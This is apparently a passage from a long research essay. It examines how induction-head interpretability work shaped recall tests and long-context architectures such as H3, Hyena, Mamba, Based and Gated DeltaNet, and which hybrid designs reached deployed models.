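Standard software writes the result of each step to the processor's main memory and reads it back for the next one, and these transfers can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashConv does all the steps together in the small, fast memory on the chip. It also rewrites the Fourier transform as matrix multiplications. This takes more operations, but the A100 chip that Fu and colleagues used has special units for matrix multiplication, which perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, compared with 40 trillion for its general-purpose units at the same precision.

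The fast memory can hold sequences of up to about 8,000 tokens. FlashConv splits longer sequences into chunks, which works because a state-space model can also run as a recurrence. For each chunk, it computes the convolution within the chunk, adds the contribution from the state at the end of the previous chunk, and passes an updated state to the next. Fu and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as one large convolution.

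FlashConv therefore speeds up training without changing the function the model computes. It doesn't contribute to H3's advantage in the table, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Its benefits aren't specific to H3 either, since it also doubled the speed of S4.

So only part of what the H3 paper achieved could be due to induction heads. Without Anthropic's papers, the same lab could have published FlashConv with S4 or GSS, and training state-space models would have sped up by the same amount. The hybrids' faster text generation doesn't depend on recall either. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated up to 2.4 times as many tokens per second as a transformer, mainly because most of its layers can run as recurrences, which is also true of S4 and GSS layers.

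### Hyena on ordinary text

Hyena was meant to make the remaining attention layers unnecessary. Poli and colleagues reported that it matched a transformer's perplexity on sequences of 2,048 tokens with about 20% less training computation. It also did far better than H3 on their hardest recall tests.

Gu and Dao later compared H3 and Hyena under equal conditions, in models of about 350 million parameters trained on the Pile. Hyena reached a perplexity of 10.24 and H3 10.30, so the very large difference in Poli and colleagues' recall test came with almost no difference on ordinary text. So much recall may rarely be useful in a model of this size. The difference in recall may also have been specific to Poli and colleagues' set-up, because Gu and Dao found that H3 and Hyena did about equally well on the induction task, which they say contradicts the earlier result.

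Whether a new model matches "a transformer" also depends on which transformer. Gu and Dao compared several attention-free models, at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with a strong transformer recipe that included improvements from Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. They reported that Mamba was the first attention-free model to match it. Mamba was their own design, but the result suggests that Hyena had matched an older transformer recipe.

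### Selection in Mamba

S4, H3 and Hyena all treat every token in the same way once it reaches the long-term memory. In Mamba, the current token determines how the memory changes:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

The model computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the token at position $t$, whereas in S4 they are the same at every position. (The Mamba paper has a more complicated factor in front of $B_t$, but Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released software uses $\Delta_t$.) The step length $\Delta_t$ is positive and $A$ is negative, so the old state shrinks at every step. With $A=-1$ and $\Delta_t=0.01$, the model keeps 99% of its state and takes in almost nothing of the new token. With $\Delta_t=5$, it keeps less than 1% of its state and effectively starts again from the new token.

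$B_t$ and $C_t$ do the work of keys and queries. If $A$ is a single number, the recurrence unrolls into

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t} (C_t\cdot B_j)\;e^{A(\Delta_{j+1}+\dots+\Delta_t)}\,\Delta_j\,x_j$$

This is linear attention in which $x_j$ is the value and each later token determines how much of it is forgotten. Mamba also passes its input through a short convolution first, so $B_j$ can depend on the token at $j-1$ while $C_t$ depends on the token at $t$. The product $C_t\cdot B_j$ can then be large when these two tokens match, as in an induction head.

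From H3 to Mamba, Gu and Dao changed both the layer that carries information along the sequence and the block around it (the arrangement of projections, gates and convolution), so they tested the two changes separately. Mamba's block drops the first of H3's two multiplications, in which the shifted keys control which values enter the long-term memory.

| Layer inside the block | Perplexity in H3's block | Perplexity in Mamba's block |
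|---|---|---|
| Hyena's long convolution | 10.24 | 10.75 |
| S4 with complex numbers | 10.30 | 10.54 |
| S4 with real numbers | 10.34 | 10.56 |
| Selective state-space layer | 8.95 | 8.69 |

Most of Mamba's improvement over H3 comes from its selective layer. Perplexity falls by 1.61 points from H3 (10.30) to Mamba (8.69), and putting the selective layer into H3's block lowers it by 1.35 points. Switching to Mamba's block without the selective layer makes the model slightly worse.

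H3's first multiplication therefore helped a little when the layer was not selective. With selection, the model did slightly better without the multiplication, probably because the product $B_t x_t$ already links a key to a value. Within a year of H3's publication, two people who had worked on or advised it had replaced a central part of its recall circuit with something more effective.

In further ablations, perplexity was 10.93 without any selection. It fell to 10.15 when the token determined only $B_t$, 9.98 with only $C_t$, 9.81 with only $\Delta_t$, and 8.71 with all three. The most useful single component was therefore the step length $\Delta_t$, which corresponds to the old gates of recurrent networks.

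Gu and Dao enlarged the state from 1 number per channel to 16, which added only about 1% to the model's parameters. This improved perplexity by just 0.07 points when $B$ and $C$ were constant, but by 1.02 when both depended on the token. The extra memory helped little unless the model could control what it wrote there and read back. The experiment is better evidence that looking things up by their content helps with ordinary text than H3's comparison is, because it changes one property at a time. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from exact copying over long distances, which is what induction heads do.

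Gu and Dao used the induction task to motivate selection in Mamba, but selective copying, which comes from older memory tests, also showed the need for it. On selective copying, S4 scored 18% without gates and 57% in H3's gated block, while the selective layer scored 97% without gates. It is therefore unclear how much of Mamba's gain should be credited to the induction-head papers.

Speed was the larger obstacle. Gu and Dao write that earlier researchers had tried special cases of selection, but that S4 and its successors kept their matrices constant for efficiency. A selective layer is no longer a convolution, so neither the Fourier transform nor FlashConv can compute it. Gu and Dao split the recurrence into pieces that a graphics processor can handle in parallel, kept the large state in the chip's fast memory, and recomputed it during training instead of storing it. Their version ran up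 to 40 times as fast as a standard implementation. The timing of Mamba's release probably depended more on this algorithm than on any recall test.

### Short convolutions

Mamba kept one part of H3 that closely resembles Anthropic's smeared keys. H3's developers described it as a state-space model with a shift matrix, but Gu and Dao call it "a standard local convolution". Allen-Zhu traces the short convolutions in Mamba, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet to H3. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet's short convolutions as coming directly after the projections that produce queries, keys and values.

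According to Lahoti and colleagues, several papers have found the short convolution important, including those on Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. GLA, a form of linear attention whose memory fades at a rate determined by the current token, originally had no short convolution. Allen-Zhu reports that in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the only clearly visible difference among the linear models was between GLA with a short convolution and GLA without one. The effects of more elaborate changes, such as the delta rule, were not clearly visible at that scale.

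An earlier part of Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), introduced Canon layers, which extend the idea to other places in a model. A Canon layer adds to each vector a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i\odot h_{t-i}$$

The weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned, but even fixed random weights gave large gains in the earlier experiments. This suggests that access to the neighbouring tokens matters more than how the model combines them. A complete set has these layers before the attention, after the attention projections, before the MLP and inside the MLP. Together they add less than 0.2% to a transformer's parameters.

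Allen-Zhu trained transformers of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with and without Canon layers. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon version matched the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer training tokens, and its perplexity on WikiText was 9.19 instead of 9.60. Allen-Zhu has an interest in these layers succeeding, but tuned the ordinary transformer too, and the Canon version did better at every size. The Canon version also used a different positional encoding, so the convolutions may not account for all of the improvement.

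Transformers gained from this even though they can form previous-token heads on their own. Olsson and colleagues had seen a small-scale version of the same effect in 2022, when smeared keys made deeper transformers improve earlier in training. According to Allen-Zhu, two open models with more than 500 billion parameters, Inkling and Marin, have since used short convolutions on their keys, and Inkling also uses them on its values.

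The linear models in these experiments already had short convolutions after their projections, and Allen-Zhu added Canon layers in the other three places. The table shows average percentage scores on 13 standard benchmarks for improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet with equal memory and parameters.

| Parameters | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | GLA with Canon | Gated DeltaNet with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
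| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

Gated DeltaNet's lead nearly disappears when both models mix neighbouring tokens more thoroughly. Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule may mostly have been helping the model use the last few tokens. However, these benchmarks mainly test knowledge and common sense. The delta rule corrects stored associations, so it should matter most when a text gives a key a new value. The benchmark questions rarely involve this, so their averages may understate the rule's value.

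Mamba-3 works without a separate short convolution. Its update includes the previous token's contribution directly:

$$z_t = \gamma_t B_t x_t + \beta_t B_{t-1}x_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is what the model adds to its state, and the coefficients $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ depend on the current token. Lahoti and colleagues derived this rule from a more accurate way of turning a continuous equation into steps, and note that it amounts to a convolution over two tokens. They also add learned constants, called biases, to $B$ and $C$. Their ablation with 440 million parameters gave the following results.

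| Version of Mamba-3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Without biases and without the new update | 16.68 |
| Without biases | 16.49 |
| Complete | 15.72 |
| Complete, plus a short convolution | 15.85 |

Adding the convolution made the complete model slightly worse, although a difference of 0.13 in one small comparison may mean nothing. More convincingly, at 1.5 billion parameters Mamba-3 reached a perplexity of 10.35 without the convolution, while Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which use it, reached 10.45 and 10.47. The ablation doesn't include a version with the convolution but without the biases and the new update, so it doesn't show whether the older convolution would have worked just as well as those two additions.

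The new update also isn't a direct substitute for H3's shift. H3 multiplies the previous token's key by the current token's value, which is the pairing that recall needs. Mamba-3's update adds the previous token's key-value product to the current one, without pairing one token's key with the other's value. The biases may make up for this. When $B$ and $C$ contain constants, part of each past input reaches the output whatever its content, and recent inputs count most because the memory fades. One layer can therefore pass recent tokens to a later layer, which can use them as keys, much as a transformer builds an induction head from two layers. Lahoti and colleagues hypothesize only that the biases act like a convolution, but this two-layer mechanism would explain why removing the biases did more damage than the further step of removing the new update.

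A recurrent language model therefore still needs some way to combine neighbouring tokens, but it no longer needs a separate convolution for this. The short convolution has proved the most durable of the parts of H3 that resemble the induction circuit, and it helps even in models with many attention layers. But Anthropic's papers were least necessary for this part, because Primer and RWKV had it before those papers came out. Mamba, GLA and Gated DeltaNet could have adopted it from Primer or RWKV without H3.

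## Recall tests since 2023: what they found and how they steered later designs

By mid-2023, H3 and Hyena had done about as well as attention on their developers' recall tests, so recall no longer looked like a weakness of such models. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found in *Zoology* (December 2023) that it was still a weakness. Several of them worked in the Stanford lab that had developed H3, and Michael Poli, one of Hyena's lead developers, was a co-author.

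Tests like theirs are a second way in which the induction-head papers may have affected architectures, besides any influence on particular layers.

### How much of the gap comes from recall

Simran Arora and her colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile and compared their predictions token by token. To find the tokens where recall would help, they looked for repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens. If "Tim Rice" occurs twice in a text, the second "Rice" counts as a recall token, because a model can predict it by finding the earlier "Tim" and copying what came next. They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorised those. The remaining recall tokens, which are the ones an induction head would get right, made up 6.4% of the text.

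The table shows perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Reported share of the gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100% |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98% |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 66% |
| Long convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 | 41% |

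The last column is the part of the gap that would close if the model matched attention on recall tokens alone:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p\,(\ell_{\text{recall}}-\ell^{*}_{\text{recall}})}{\ell-\ell^{*}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's average loss, $\ell^{*}$ is the attention model's, and $p$ is the fraction of tokens that are recall tokens. H3's loss on recall tokens is 0.89 nats higher than attention's. Because these tokens are rare, this adds about 0.06 nats to its average loss, out of a total gap of 0.095 nats. On average, Simran Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the gap to recall.

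The individual figures behind that average vary widely, and not all of them are reliable. The perplexities in Hyena's row imply a share of roughly 70%, not 98%. The method also counts only exact repetitions, so it misses cases where a model has to recall something the text worded differently. But the weakness is hard to dispute. A 70-million-parameter transformer had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times its size, trained on five times as much text, had 3.43.

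They also tested the explanation by adding attention to three layers of a simple model made of gates and convolutions, then varying the positions at which the model could use it.

| Where the three layers use attention | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| At random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| Where the current token has occurred before | 9.54 | 2.35 |
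| Everywhere | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Attention at repeated tokens alone brought the model close to the full transformer's perplexity of 9.44, while attention at random positions made the model worse. However, more than half of the overall improvement came from non-recall tokens, whose perplexity fell from 11.52 to 10.50. Common words also repeat, and attention may help at those positions in ways other than copying. The experiment is good evidence that attention matters most where the model can look something up, but weaker evidence that exact copying explains nearly all of attention's advantage.

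### Why the earlier tests missed it

The older recall tests had one query per sequence, always in the same place, and used fewer than 50 different symbols. Real text requires many lookups at irregular distances, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so Simran Arora and her colleagues designed multi-query associative recall. A model might read A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then see the keys A, C, F, E and B again, and have to return 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Formally, the task uses the same rule as an induction head. If the token at any position $i$ also occurred at an earlier position $j$, the model must output the token at $j+1$.

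With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a two-layer attention model needed vectors of only 64 numbers to solve the task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. H3, Hyena and RWKV got more than 90% right only if their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. The main reason is that a convolution's weights depend on the distance between tokens. If one phrase recurs after nine tokens and another after ten, attention finds both by comparing their content, while a convolution needs filters that happen to cover both distances. The three models learned approximate solutions that worked only for some distances.

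*Zoology* is unusually explicit about the role of interpretability. It cites both Anthropic papers for the argument that recall predicts how well a model learns from context, and adds that "as a result" researchers adopted associative recall as a tool for designing architectures. The appendix describes the work as inspired by mechanistic interpretability, but it also traces research on associative recall back to a 1969 paper on associative memory by David Willshaw and colleagues and to John Hopfield's 1982 networks. It describes the tests of 2014 and 2016 as very similar to the single-question version that H3's developers used.

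Anthropic's measurement was closer to the new task than H3's tests were. When Olsson and colleagues repeated a sequence of random tokens, nearly every token in the second copy required a separate lookup. If H3's developers had used such sequences instead of simplifying the task, they would probably have noticed the remaining weakness a year earlier. During that year, the simplified tests gave researchers the false impression that gates and convolutions had solved the problem.

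### The designs that followed

In early 2024, much of the same team used the new task to design a model called Based, described in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024). They first trained six kinds of model with memories of different sizes. Within each kind, models with larger memories almost always had better recall, but recall still varied widely between kinds with equally large memories. Among existing designs, Mamba made the best use of a small memory, while H3 and Hyena were well behind.

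Based combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a window of only 64 tokens, plus some layers with short convolutions. Its developers had found that linear attention alone struggled with recall. They suspected that it lacked the precision to shift and compare neighbouring tokens, and they cite *Zoology* and the H3 paper for this explanation. To enlarge the memory, they approximated the exponential function in softmax by the first terms of its Taylor series:

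$$\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k) = 1 + q\cdot k + \frac{(q\cdot k)^2}{2}$$

Writing the squared term as a dot product requires longer vectors. A key with 16 numbers becomes one with 153, so the memory grows almost tenfold without adding parameters.

The next table compares models with about 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The extraction test, FDA, requires a model to find particular details in a document.

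| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens | Extraction (accuracy in %) | Common-sense tasks (average in %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 1.74 | 73.2 | 47.6 |
| Based | 7.43 | 1.87 | 24.4 | 46.7 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 1.96 | 12.9 | 46.8 |

Mamba nearly matched the transformer on overall perplexity and common-sense tasks, but on extraction it got only about a sixth as many answers right. The recall test helped the developers of Based find a better design, which got twice as many right as Mamba but still far fewer than the transformer. Ten billion tokens is little training for models of this size, and the differences might shrink with more. Short convolutions also mattered more than perplexity suggests. Removing them from a smaller version of Based raised perplexity only from 8.65 to 8.74 but reduced extraction accuracy from 11.7% to 2.4%.

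In June 2024, Yang and colleagues presented a faster algorithm for DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, as a way to improve linear attention's weak retrieval from context. Schlag and colleagues had already made a similar case, though, before anyone had described induction heads.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tried to turn such tests into a general method, which they called mechanistic architecture design (MAD). A candidate design, in a version with just two blocks, goes through six tasks that take minutes to train:

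- multi-query recall
- recall with keys and values of several tokens
- recall with irrelevant tokens mixed in
- selective copying
- compressing a sequence into a single token
- memorising fixed facts

They compared 21 designs in this way and trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to test whether the scores predicted perplexity. Among successive improvements of Hyena, versions with higher average scores had lower perplexity at every training budget. The relation was noisier across different families of models, and scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, possibly because all the designs did about equally well on it.

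Poli and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues, the H3 paper and *Zoology*, among others, for inspiring the tasks. The compression task came from other interpretability research, a 2023 forum post by Neel Nanda and colleagues on how language models recall facts. Nanda also co-wrote both induction-head papers. He and his colleagues had found that early layers often gather information from several tokens into one, and Poli and colleagues built a test of that ability. Architecture researchers therefore took at least two of their test ideas from interpretability, and for the second there was no 2016 version they could have used instead.

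How much their models improved as a result is less clear. MAD's main recommendation was to mix attention with layers that need less compute, and the best language models had attention in a quarter of their sequence-mixing layers, or a tenth when memory use was also counted. Mehta and colleagues and H3's developers had already built such hybrids in 2022. The tests confirmed that the combination worked well and helped to set the proportions.

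### What a fixed-size memory can't hold

Recall has a limit that no clever layer can avoid. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values, while a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ different texts of length $n$. If a model has to be able to repeat any of them exactly, each text needs a state of its own, so

$$b \ge n\log_2 V$$

The state therefore has to grow in proportion to the text. Simran Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for multi-query recall in the Based paper. In contrast, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially long relative to its size. They also found that transformers learned to copy more efficiently than models with a fixed-size state, and that large pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving information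 from a text.

The counting argument alone sets a loose limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random token carries about 15.6 bits, so a state of one million 16-bit numbers could in principle store about a million random tokens. Ordinary text is much more predictable and would take less space. Real models lose details long before reaching this limit, because training doesn't produce such compact storage and because they must select what to store before later text determines what is needed. Better layers can therefore still improve recall a great deal, though they can't make it perfect for texts of unlimited length.

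The limit also doesn't rule out hybrids, since even a few attention layers keep a cache that grows with the text. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), by NVIDIA researchers working with Mamba's developers, compared a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid had the highest average on 12 common language tasks, 2.65 points above the transformer. This is much stronger evidence for hybrids than the H3 paper offered, because the models were many times larger and had the same training. NVIDIA later built *Nemotron-H* (2025) with attention in only about 8% of its layers, counting the layers that process each token separately.

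### How different models solve the same recall task

Two models can score equally well on a recall test and still compute the answer in different ways. To look for such differences, *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) applied interpretability methods to small models of seven kinds. (Aryaman Arora, who led this work, is a different person from Simran Arora, who worked on *Zoology* and Based.) Each model read 32 key-value pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and then had to return the value for one key.

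They damage the input, then repair the model's internal state at a single position. Suppose the text is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, followed by the question C. They replace the first C with another key, and the model can no longer answer 3. They then rerun the damaged text, but at one position they replace the vector entering the second layer with the one from the undamaged text. If the model answers 3 again, the information it needed was at that position.

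In an induction circuit, the first layer copies the key's identity to the position of its value, so a repair at the value should work. If a model instead does the whole lookup in its first layer, the answer is already at the question at the end, and only a repair there should help. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for two-layer models with 256-dimensional vectors.

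| Model | Undamaged text | Damaged key | Repaired at the value | Repaired at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| Gates and convolutions only | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based use a two-layer induction mechanism. Mamba and DeltaNet do nearly all the computation for the task in one layer. Hyena does too but rarely succeeds, and H3 doesn't learn the task at any size tested.

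H3 had scored 99.8% on its developers' own associative recall task, which used only ten symbols. With thousands of possible keys, H3 no longer has a separate part of its memory for each one, and the stored values start to interfere with one another. Like the original task, the new one has a single question per text, so a larger vocabulary and more pairs are enough to make H3 fail, even without repeated questions.

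The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because Aryaman Arora and colleagues, through an early configuration mistake, trained every model with position embeddings (vectors that mark each token's place in the text), which only attention was supposed to have. In their comparison, state-space models generally did worse with the embeddings than without them. This might change the smaller differences between models, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 90% and 1%.

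They then examined Mamba's single layer. Mamba failed completely without its short convolution, or with one that covered only the current token. It began to succeed once the convolution also covered the previous token. When they repaired the convolution's output directly, they found that it carried the key's identity forward, usually to the next key rather than to the value, because from there the convolution can reach both the key and its value. The state-space part then does the retrieval. They conclude that Mamba performs a kind of induction, with the convolution in the role of the previous-token head. Mamba needs the convolution for this task, but a short convolution is not sufficient in general, since Hyena also has one and mostly fails.

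The results were different on a second task, associative treecall, in which an artificial grammar generates the text and related tokens, like a subject and its verb, can be any distance apart. Mamba did best overall, and reached 93.4% even without short convolutions. Without them, it used two layers and stored the association at the value's position, as a transformer does. Short convolutions are thus a shortcut for associations between neighbouring tokens, and a selective model can form other associations without them. All these results come from tiny models on artificial data, so large language models may behave differently.

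Aryaman Arora and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment when discussing earlier work on short convolutions. H3's developers never mentioned the experiment. By 2025, architecture researchers had recognised its relevance, but the short convolution was already standard.

### Did the tests speed up progress?

The case that recall tests steered later designs starts with the weakness of the usual measures, which made Mamba look almost equal to a transformer. Recall tests revealed the difference in minutes on tiny models, so researchers who had to pay for every large training run could discard bad designs early. Simran Arora and colleagues say explicitly that the induction-head papers led the field to adopt these tests. Based is the clearest example of a model that came out of these tests.

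The dates limit how much the improved tests can have contributed. Mamba introduced selection, the largest single improvement in this family of models, in December 2023. *Zoology* introduced the multi-query recall test the same month, so the test didn't lead to selection. Hybrid models had already been in use for more than a year, and developers could see from ordinary benchmarks that a few attention layers helped.

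Older recall tests could also have shown much of what the later ones did. In February 2021, Schlag and colleagues tested linear attention with up to 600 different keys. H3's memory would very likely have failed that test too, even though each key arrived with its value and the model had to answer only one query. In this respect it was a better test than the simplified ones that H3's developers used almost two years later. But researchers did not yet have the reason to care about such results that Olsson and colleagues later gave them.

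They might soon have found another reason to test recall. Bo Peng had noticed that small models had trouble copying names, and anyone who compared the errors of Hyena and a transformer on real text, as Simran Arora and colleagues did, would have seen names and rare phrases among the worst cases. That comparison requires two trained models and a count of repeated word pairs, but no knowledge of attention heads. It became obvious to try once attention-free models came close to transformers in perplexity, which RWKV was on course to do by late 2022. The induction-head papers therefore probably brought recall testing forward by some months, perhaps as much as a year, and researchers lost part of that lead by relying on tests that were too easy.

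## Which long-context architectures reached deployed models

Better layers and recall tests could speed up AI only if developers built the layers into models that people use. By late 2026, they had done so in two of the largest open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion, both combine subquadratic layers with attention. But other leading open models reached equally long contexts with attention alone, and outsiders don't know what the strongest closed models use.

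### Hybrid models in use

The table lists the main released language models with subquadratic layers.

| Model | Developer | Release | Subquadratic layer | Such layers per attention layer | Context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | March 2024 | Mamba | 7 | 256,000 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | Lightning Attention | 7 | up to 4 million |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI | July 2025 | Gated short convolution | 1.7 | 32,000 |
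| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | September 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 | 256,000 |
| Granite 4.0 | IBM | October 2025 | Mamba-2 | 9 | 128,000 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | October 2025 | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 | 1 million |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | December 2025 to June 2026 | Mamba-2 | 3.8 in the smallest version | 1 million |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 2.9 | 1 million |
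| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 | 256,000 in training |

Alibaba's Qwen team has combined Gated DeltaNet with attention in its models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Vultr, a cloud provider, lists the largest Qwen3.8 with 92 layers and a context of 262,000 tokens that users can extend to about a million. Smaller developers have also adopted Gated DeltaNet layers. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) reported in December that the Allen Institute for AI used them in Olmicro, a family of small open models.

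Every model in the table keeps some attention. Developers have also released language models without any, including the RWKV series and a few pure Mamba models, but these are much smaller than the largest hybrids. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, gives the usual reason for keeping attention, which is that a fixed-size memory has limited recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids using either Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2, the attention layers retrieve information, while the linear layers help build the query that determines what is retrieved. A linear layer in a hybrid is therefore useful even if its own recall is poor, so the very large differences between linear layers in recall tests of pure models overstate how much the choice of layer matters in deployed models.

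A hybrid saves memory in proportion to the number of attention layers it replaces. The introduction's example, a model shaped like Llama 2 7B, needed about 52 gigabytes of key-value cache for 100,000 tokens. With attention in only a quarter of its layers, it would need about 13 gigabytes plus a small fixed state.

The gain in speed is harder to isolate. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a hybrid with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. With 8,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens, the model generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. NVIDIA attributes much of this to the Mamba layers, which reduce the computation attention requires and the size of the cache. But NVIDIA ran its own model on different software from the others, and the models differ in many other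 ways.

### Where the deployed layers come from

Jamba, Granite 4.0 and Nemotron 3 use layers based on Mamba, which built on H3. For example, the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how Nemotron 3 Super interleaves Mamba-2 layers with attention layers and expert layers (groups of MLPs of which the model uses only a few per token). Without the research that led from S4 through H3 to Mamba, these models would have needed a different main component.

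MiniMax-Text-01 descends from linear attention. Its Lightning Attention adds each new association to a matrix, where older ones decay at a fixed rate, much as in RetNet. It has neither Mamba's selection nor the delta rule's ability to correct a stored value.

The Qwen and Kimi models draw on both lines, since Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with Mamba-2's gate. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, refined it into Kimi Delta Attention. In Gated DeltaNet a single number $\alpha_t$ determines how much of a head's memory survives each step. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate number for each component of the key:

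$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\big(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t\,v_t k_t^\top$$

The layer can then quickly forget what it stored under some components and keep the rest for a long time. Zhang and colleagues claim their hybrid is the first to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

Both designs keep the short convolution. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, queries, keys and values all pass through one before they reach the memory, and the diagram in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) shows convolutions in the same position. So some of the largest open models now include the part of H3 that most resembles the previous-token head. Primer and RWKV had this part before Anthropic's papers.

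If H3 and Mamba had come later, the delay would probably have affected the Qwen and Kimi models less than NVIDIA's or IBM's. The Qwen and Kimi models use linear attention, the delta rule and gates that control forgetting, which are all older than H3 and Mamba, though someone would still have had to combine them.

Hyena has had little influence on large language models. Its most prominent descendant is Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, released in February 2025 by the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, and its partners. Michael Poli, one of Hyena's lead developers, worked on it. Evo 2 can process up to a million bases at once and treats each base as a token, so a single gene can take up many thousands of tokens. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, mixes Hyena-style convolutions of three different lengths with a few attention layers. This design suits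 DNA because the sequences are extremely long and contain only four letters. If the induction-head papers led to Hyena being developed earlier, they may have done the same for this kind of genomic model. That would matter for biology, but it would do little to speed up general-purpose AI.

Liquid AI's LFM2, a family of small models for phones and laptops, instead relies on its six attention layers for long-range memory. The other ten layers multiply two signals, pass the product through a convolution over three tokens, and multiply the result by a third signal. This is close to H3 without its long-term memory. Liquid AI's choice suggests that gates and a very short convolution may be the only parts of H3 worth keeping in small models that have some attention.

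### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax was among the first to put linear attention into a very large released model, but later abandoned it. MiniMax-M2, from October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, the head of the model's pre-training, explained the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main problem was that MiniMax could not reliably measure what it lost by using less attention. While the company was developing MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrid seemed as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but didn't know whether the test would still predict real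 performance in a larger model.

The worry is justified, because common benchmarks need so little context that a model can lose long-distance recall and still have a high average score. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) took trained transformers and, without retraining them, let each token attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. On average, the models kept 99% of their scores on six common benchmarks. But one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 75.6% to zero on a set of maths problems that it had to solve by writing out its reasoning.

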